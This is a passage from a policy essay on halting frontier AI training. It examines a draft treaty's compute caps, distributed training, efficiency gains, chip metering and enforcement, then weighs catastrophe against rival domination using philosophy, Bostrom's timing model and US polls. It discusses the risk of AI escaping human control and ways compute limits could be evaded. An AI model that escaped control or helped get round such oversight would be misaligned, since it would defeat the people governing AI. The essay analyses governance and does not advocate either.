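Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's measure, and a cap on training does not affect copies people already have. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and acknowledge that nobody could stop people from using the ones with published weights. Their draft would forbid modifying these models only when that takes more than 10²³ FLOP. This is one of the draft's weaker parts because, by its own figures, 16 H100s could do that much training in about ten weeks, and their owner would not have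 to declare them.

Downloaded models make it almost impossible to go back to an earlier level of AI. They are a weaker argument against stopping at the current level, because an open-weight model doesn't become much more capable unless somebody trains it further or finds better ways to use it. The date of an agreement therefore matters a great deal. If governments halted frontier training soon enough, they might prevent anyone from publishing a model that could help a terrorist make a virus. If they halted it a month after such a model was published, they would need to control who could run AI as well as who could train it. That would affect many more people, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

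### Training across many sites

Large training runs normally use thousands of chips in one place, because the chips have to exchange results constantly over fast cables. Researchers have found ways to train models with less frequent exchanges. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on computers on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6 per cent of the draft's cap.

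If developers could do the same with much bigger models, satellites would be far less useful. If slow connections caused no losses, a hundred groups of 16 H100s could do in about a week what one group does in two years. Scher and colleagues respond by treating chips that work together as a single group, wherever they are. This makes the arrangement illegal, but enforcing the rule would still require detecting it.

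A project that scattered its chips across many sites would still have to buy just as many of them, so a good register of sales would work as well as before. It would also need staff at more sites, any of whom might talk. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families for this reason. Training across many sites is therefore a more serious problem for a limit that relies on spotting large buildings than for one that relies on tracking chips from the factory.

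### How quickly a cap loses its force

The biggest threat to a long halt is that training a given capability takes less and less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the law caps training at 10²⁴. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, the same capability will take 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. It will reach the cap when *g*ᵗ = 100, which happens after *t* = log 100 / log *g* years. That is about 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year, and about 2.6 if it grows sixfold.

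| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until it falls under 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until it falls under 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Threefold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 22.7 |

Under the draft, developers would still need permission for any run above 10²² FLOP, so inspectors might spot a dangerous project even after its computing needs had fallen below the cap, but they would not monitor runs smaller than 10²² FLOP.

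The number of people who could break the agreement would also grow. Ten thousand H100s can do 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, and would cost about $310 million at the draft's 2025 price. Once the same capability takes only 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred chips costing about $3 million could produce it in the same time. Thousands of ordinary businesses could afford that, as well as the large companies and governments that can afford $310 million.

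The authorities could lower the limits as methods improved. But if they cut the 16-chip limit by two-thirds every year, it would reach a single chip in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on this path. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and say that trying to would be morally undesirable.

Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips, the most promising technology, would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread. At a threefold yearly gain, the capability in the example would have fallen below the cap before then. Governments that wanted a long halt would have to begin with human inspectors and equipment outside the chip, and start work on the meters well before signing an agreement.

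### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of efficiency gains vary because researchers measure different things. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. Ho's team estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, but their range was five to 14 months, which is equivalent to a fall of between about 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year.

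Ho's team measured how well models predict text, which misses some gains in usefulness, such as those from further training on worked problems or more time to reason. Estimates of progress that count these gains tend to be higher. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, can also make progress look faster than it is, because the compute counted for the small model leaves out the compute used to train the large one.

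In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested important improvements on small models and found much smaller gains than the headline estimates implied. They concluded that much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. This is encouraging for supporters of a cap, because developers who could train only small models might improve them much more slowly than frontier laboratories have improved theirs.

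### Whether a halt would slow the gains

A halt would probably slow the gains in efficiency, though how much depends on what it forbids. Laboratories find better methods by running experiments, some of them very large, and investors fund these because they expect better models to earn the money back. A cap on training would rule out the largest experiments and remove much of the funding. It would also end the supply of ever larger models that smaller ones can be trained to imitate.

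A cap on compute that left research alone could instead speed up efficiency gains, though. Developers who can't use more compute have a strong reason to use it better, as DeepSeek did when it was short of advanced American chips. Some improvements also take few resources to discover. Eight researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A single discovery like that could undermine an agreement with little warning.

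This is why the draft bans research as well as large training runs. Defenders of open societies have more reason to resist the research ban than any other provision, since governments would have to decide which ideas about computing people may publish. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. But a nuclear weapon also needs uranium or plutonium, so a leaked idea isn't enough to make one, whereas an efficient training method may need only computers that people already own. The research ban would probably still slow progress considerably, because most researchers want a salary and want to work legally, but a government running a secret project could ignore it.

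AI systems that do research make limits harder to check and enforce. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate much of its own development, because after that point inspectors would have to examine what people used AI for as well as what they trained. They thought the models of August 2025 did not obviously have this ability. If Dario Amodei is right that AI has since begun to speed up its own development, the agreement they believed would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" may no longer be enough. In that case, a new version would need to monitor how people use the most capable existing models.

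### What limits could buy

The most realistic benefit is a delay of a few years. In the worked example, the dangerous capability would stay above the cap for two and a half years even with a sixfold yearly gain. Researchers could use that time, although Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough and want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades. A longer halt would depend more on restricting research.

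Limits could also give warning that a country was breaking them, but perhaps not much. The draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using AI. A country with a million H100s in monitored data centres could expel the inspectors and, if it could connect all the chips, do 10²⁶ FLOP in little more than a day. Preparing the software and data would take longer, and inspectors might notice that work beforehand. Scher and colleagues say that destroying the chips and dismantling the supply chain might give the world a decade or more of warning, but people would lose the benefits of the AI they already use. They mention a compromise in which the United States and China would each install switches that could permanently disable the other's data centres.

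Limits on chips would leave fewer groups able to build the most dangerous AI systems, at least for some years. The remaining risk would be easier to manage, because the US government can watch the Chinese government far more closely than it can watch thousands of companies. Either government could still cheat. Inspectors could become fairly confident that China had no secret site with 100,000 chips, but they could never be sure that it had none with 500. Whether that is good enough depends on what 500 chips can do, which would change every year. The limits would also give little protection if somebody found a completely different way to build AI that needed hardly any chips.

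Enforcement would need little force at first. A small country that refused to sign the agreement could not make advanced chips, so export controls and sanctions would probably be enough to stop it. If a few hundred chips later became enough for a banned AI project, the country might already own them, and other countries would have to choose between tolerating the project and attacking it. Attacks would also be harder by then, because the target could be one floor of an office building. Using force against a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous at any stage, so an agreement with one would depend on each side believing that it could not cheat and win.

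The need for surveillance would grow in the same way. Inspecting large data centres would resemble what American regulators already do at nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident inspectors. Tracking researchers is more intrusive, even if it affects only thousands of people. Monitoring consumer computers would affect almost everybody, but a halt would need it only if efficiency kept improving despite governments' attempts to stop it. The critics' fear of "systematic surveillance and control" is therefore exaggerated for a limit of a few years on the largest training runs, but much more reasonable for a halt that has to last for decades.

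## Where the disagreement is about values

Advocates and critics could agree on how likely AI is to escape control, how long America's lead is and whether China would cheat, and still give a government opposite advice. Slowing down makes one disaster less likely and another more likely, and people differ about which would be worse.

### A break-even rule

The comparison of risks on which the national-security argument depended can be written as a rule. Leaving other costs aside for now, slowing down is worth it when:

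(fall in the chance of catastrophe) × (badness of catastrophe) > (rise in the chance of rival domination) × (badness of domination)

Suppose slowing down would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 7 per cent and raise the chance of Chinese domination from 10 to 25 per cent. The rise of 15 percentage points is five times the fall of 3, so slowing down is better only if catastrophe is more than five times as bad as domination.

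The percentages are matters of fact, even if they are hard to estimate. Whether catastrophe is more than five times as bad as domination is a moral question that can't be settled with better intelligence about China. Someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad will want to slow down, and someone who thinks it is twice as bad will want to race. But their disagreement matters only if the break-even point is between two and 20. If slowing raised the chance of domination by just 3 points, the break-even point would be one, and both of them would want to slow down.

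In *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a different rule for a similar Cold War choice, between risking nuclear war and risking Soviet domination. When nobody can estimate the odds or the harms precisely, he argued, it is rational to choose the option that makes disaster of any kind least likely. In the example, the total chance of disaster is 20 per cent with racing and 32 per cent with slowing, so his rule favours racing. But he meant the rule for disasters of roughly similar size, and deciding whether these two are similar raises the same moral question as before.

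### Life under a rival

An American who counts only living Americans can find the ratio by estimating how much domination would reduce the value of life. Suppose catastrophe means that everyone dies. If domination would take away half of what makes life worth living, catastrophe is twice as bad and America should race. If domination would take away a tenth, catastrophe is ten times as bad and America should slow down.

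The disagreement depends partly on what China would do with its power and partly on what is wrong with being dominated. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argued that a person is unfree whenever somebody else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. If he is right, Americans would lose something important even under a Chinese government that left them alone. Judith Shklar's *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989) put cruelty, and the fear of it, first among political evils. Someone who agreed with her would worry less about who held ultimate power and more about whether people had to fear the police.

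Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued about nearly the same choice in *The New Leader* in 1958. Russell thought that even worldwide communist rule would be better than a war that ended the human race, because tyrannies soften or fall in time. Hook denied that survival was the highest value and preferred risking war to giving up freedom.

### Fellow citizens and everyone else

A president has special duties to Americans, but philosophers disagree about where such duties come from. David Miller argued in *On Nationality* (1995) that sharing a national identity gives people greater duties to one another than to strangers. Robert Goodin argued in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that special duties are a way of dividing up the duties everyone owes to everyone, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a particular doctor. A doctor should put her own patients first,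 but she may not help them by endangering another doctor's patients.

Partiality can change the ratio a great deal. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States. Suppose Chinese domination would be as bad as death for each of them and would not affect anyone else. Someone who counts all people equally would then think extinction 25 times as bad as domination, and would want to slow down. An American would prefer racing in the example only if they valued a fellow citizen more than six times as much as a foreigner. If domination took away only half the value of an American life, they would have to value a fellow citizen more than 16 times as much.

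Most people who fear Chinese domination expect it to reach well beyond America. If it harmed nearly everyone outside China equally, its victims would be mostly the same people as those of an AI catastrophe, and partiality towards compatriots would hardly change how bad one is relative to the other. Endangering foreigners is also different from failing to protect them. Miller thinks that nations must respect the basic rights of outsiders, so even his view doesn't obviously allow an American company to risk everyone's life for America's benefit.

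### Future people and permanent rule

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent the existence of all the people who might have lived later. He expected most people to disagree. Jan Narveson had argued in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973) that morality is about making people happy, not creating more happy people. On his view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but nobody suffers by never being born.

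Whether someone who agrees with Parfit should want to slow down depends on how long domination would last. Assume, again for illustration, that domination would halve the value of every life in the world while it lasted, and that 100 more generations would live if no catastrophe occurred.

| Who counts | How long domination lasts | How many times as bad catastrophe is |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | The rest of their lives | 2 |
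| 100 generations | Three generations | 67 |
| 100 generations | For ever | 2 |

With a break-even point of five, slowing is the better choice only in the middle row. If domination would be permanent, counting future people makes both disasters worse in the same proportion. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord accordingly counts both extinction and a dystopia from which humanity can never recover as existential catastrophes.

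The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The Totalitarian Threat*, gave two reasons why past totalitarian regimes loosened or fell. Their leaders died, as Stalin and Mao did, and their subjects could see that people elsewhere lived better. Under a world government, there would be no outsiders to compare with, and AI officials who never aged or changed their minds might solve the problem of leaders dying. Caplan also feared that people might create a world government to prevent disasters, so permanent tyranny could result from enforcing a halt to AI development as well as from racing to build it.

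The chance that domination would be permanent can therefore matter more than the philosophy. In the example with 100 generations, if domination would last either three generations or for ever, slowing is better unless the chance of it lasting for ever is above about 38 per cent. Two people who agree with Parfit could still disagree about whether the chance is that high.

### Bostrom's case for people now alive

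*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, an average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

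That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of waiting costs an average person a chance of about 1 in 40 of dying before superintelligence arrives. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, his formula gives these results:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
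| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Slow research isn't worth waiting for, and very fast research is soon finished. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still almost 19 per cent. In Bostrom's other versions, the delays differ but the pattern is much the same. People who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with their lives, should usually wait longer, while those who expect a much better life afterwards should wait less.

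The model overstates the harm of short delays because it gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. In the break-even example, slowing down cut the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. If that took two years, Bostrom's assumption would put the chance of dying in the meantime at about 5 per cent, and the delay would not be worth it even without considering China. The actual death rate puts that chance at about 1.5 per cent, so the delay would be worth it for people now alive, at least before considering China.

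Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is late, when a laboratory has a system that is nearly ready. Researchers can then test the system itself, and he expects safety to improve fastest in the following months. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead this way, because nobody has to enforce the pause and it ends when a competitor catches up. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan takes the same form and also requires a lead.

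Bostrom says that none of this amounts to a policy recommendation. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set aside a companion analysis of how to minimise existential risk, and that it might never get done. For anyone who shares Parfit's view, that analysis matters most.

### Liberty and safety

The break-even rule also omits the loss of freedom from a slowdown, which is certain, while domination and catastrophe are only possible. Suppose domination has a badness of 10 and catastrophe a badness of 60. Slowing down then prevents 1.8 units of expected harm from catastrophe (3 per cent of 60) and adds 1.5 from domination (15 per cent of 10). A loss of freedom only 3 per cent as bad as domination would cancel the net benefit of 0.3. People who value liberty highly can therefore reject a slowdown that would otherwise be barely worthwhile.

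Defenders of liberty can support some limits. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that conduct which brings a "definite risk of damage" to others is a matter for morality or law. An advocate can say that laboratories are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, and the critic will answer that the risk isn't definite. Robert Nozick, a libertarian, accepted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may sometimes forbid risky acts, provided they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. A government that froze AI development might then owe compensation to a start-up that could no longer compete, but it is harder to see how it could compensate a patient who died waiting for a cure.

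### The burden of proof

People also have to decide what to do without knowing the probabilities. If slowing AI development would cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 to 5 percentage points and raise the chance of domination by 5 to 25, then slowing breaks even when catastrophe is somewhere between 1 and 25 times as bad as domination, depending on the true figures. Someone who thinks catastrophe is ten times as bad can't tell from these ranges whether to support slowing.

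Each camp asks the other for proof. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted developers to show that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Defence planners want proof that China would slow down too. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid serious risks until someone shows they are safe. He argued that because there are risks on every side, such a rule forbids every option, including the precautions. Applied to AI, it would forbid both racing and slowing down.

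Cowen wants neither side to rely on detailed forecasts. Under his "radical agnosticism", every specific story about AI is unlikely, including the one in which everybody dies, because nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to. He adds that destruction is easier to imagine than how a complicated society holds together, so people who argue about the far future for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism.

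Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), accused Cowen of reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, he wrote, nobody would feel safe merely because the situation was so uncertain. He tried three ways of repairing the argument:

- Technologies have never killed humanity before, so perhaps the chance is close to zero. But Alexander could choose a different comparison. About a dozen times, he says, a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one, which wiped it out every time.
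- Extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes. This proves nothing, because anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing the alternatives more finely.
- Nobody has proved that AI will kill everyone. Some doctors treated the lack of studies on whether the Wuhan coronavirus spread between people as a reason to relax.

Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33 per cent and complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean almost any number. His own default, that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, is also questionable. AI might kill everyone, take control and leave people alive, or stay under human control, and these three outcomes can't each have a 50 per cent chance. But he is right that people have to justify a low probability just as they do a high one.

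The best answer to Alexander is in Cowen's essay. Cowen imagined a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that nobody can stay on the ground, because the old stability is ending anyway. Read this way, he is claiming that the uncertainty applies to stopping as much as to going ahead, not that AI will be fine. The uncertainty therefore can't count against only one option, so people can decide based on the benefits they can foresee.

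Philosophers have studied this kind of argument under the name *cluelessness*. In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves accepted the argument for cases where an act's unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, because those effects cancel out. She thought they don't cancel out when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in particular directions. The advocates' argument about control is such a reason, and Cowen declines to argue about it on their terms. So the answer shows that he hasn't committed the fallacy, but he still needs to examine their argument.

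Agnosticism also weakens the national-security case. If no one can foresee the effects of superintelligence, no one can foresee that whoever wins the AI race will win everything, or that AI will extend American dominance, as Cowen himself hoped.

### What the public says

Americans' answers depend heavily on whether a question mentions a drawback. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. The question didn't mention other countries. Gallup asked adults to choose between keeping rules on safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Four in five chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

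Other pollsters have mentioned China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters who chose caution did not have to accept losing the lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a better test, an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority wanted stricter rules even if that might give China the lead. Swartz doesn't say how large the majority was.

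Politico polled 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Dario Amodei called for slower progress. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind.

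The polling group America's New Majority Project asked the same people about AI development before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent, but half still wanted limits.

Many people want both slower AI development and an American lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, in which most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and most also thought that America must develop it faster than China. These views are compatible if China slows down too, or if America's lead is large enough that it can afford to lose some of it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72 per cent of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, but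 they weren't asked to give anything up for it.

These polls can't reveal anyone's moral ratio, because people's answers also depend on what they believe the facts are. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 per cent of 3,488 adults thought China was already ahead in developing AI, and only 12 per cent thought America was. Someone who thinks America has already lost the lead may not see a slowdown as giving it up. Differences between left and right may also reflect beliefs about the facts. In the Politico poll, 58 per cent of people on the left and 44 per cent on the right wanted a pause, but people on the left were also more likely to see at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (72 per cent compared with 61 per cent).

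The age gap is more suggestive. Pew found that 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for America to lead in AI, against 26 per cent of those under 30. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that people under 30 also worried more about the pace of AI than people over 60. The gap fits Bostrom's claim that old people have more to gain from speed and less to lose, but memories of the Cold War and young people's fears about jobs could explain it equally well.

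### Moral disputes about facts, and the reverse

Michael Kuiken and the advocates disagree about whether the American or Chinese government could control a superintelligence, which is a question of fact, although his preference for an American one sounds like a moral position. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for speed, including Bostrom's, abhorrent. Yet he is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he reaches 65, so he isn't simply putting future generations ahead of people like himself. In Bostrom's models, long delays are also best if the initial risk is very high and research reduces it steadily. Haggstrom and Bostrom may therefore disagree partly about how large the risk is.

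Scott Bessent's claim that "We can't pause on AI" rests on a value judgment. The US government could order American laboratories to stop tomorrow, but he means that the consequences would be unacceptable. Whether a system is "safe enough" to release also depends on values. Engineers can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority over how much of it other people should bear. Forecasts of "catastrophe" can also depend on a moral choice about what to count as one. A forecaster who includes permanent dictatorship will give a higher probability than one who counts only extinction, even if both expect the same future.

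One way to tell whether people disagree about facts or values is to ask what probability of extinction would change their minds. If a critic would slow down at a 50 per cent chance, and an advocate would race at one in a million, they may disagree mostly about the facts. Some people wouldn't change their minds at any probability. A few advocates think it wrong to build a machine with any chance of killing everyone unless the public has agreed to it, and some critics would refuse to live under a foreign dictatorship whatever the alternative.
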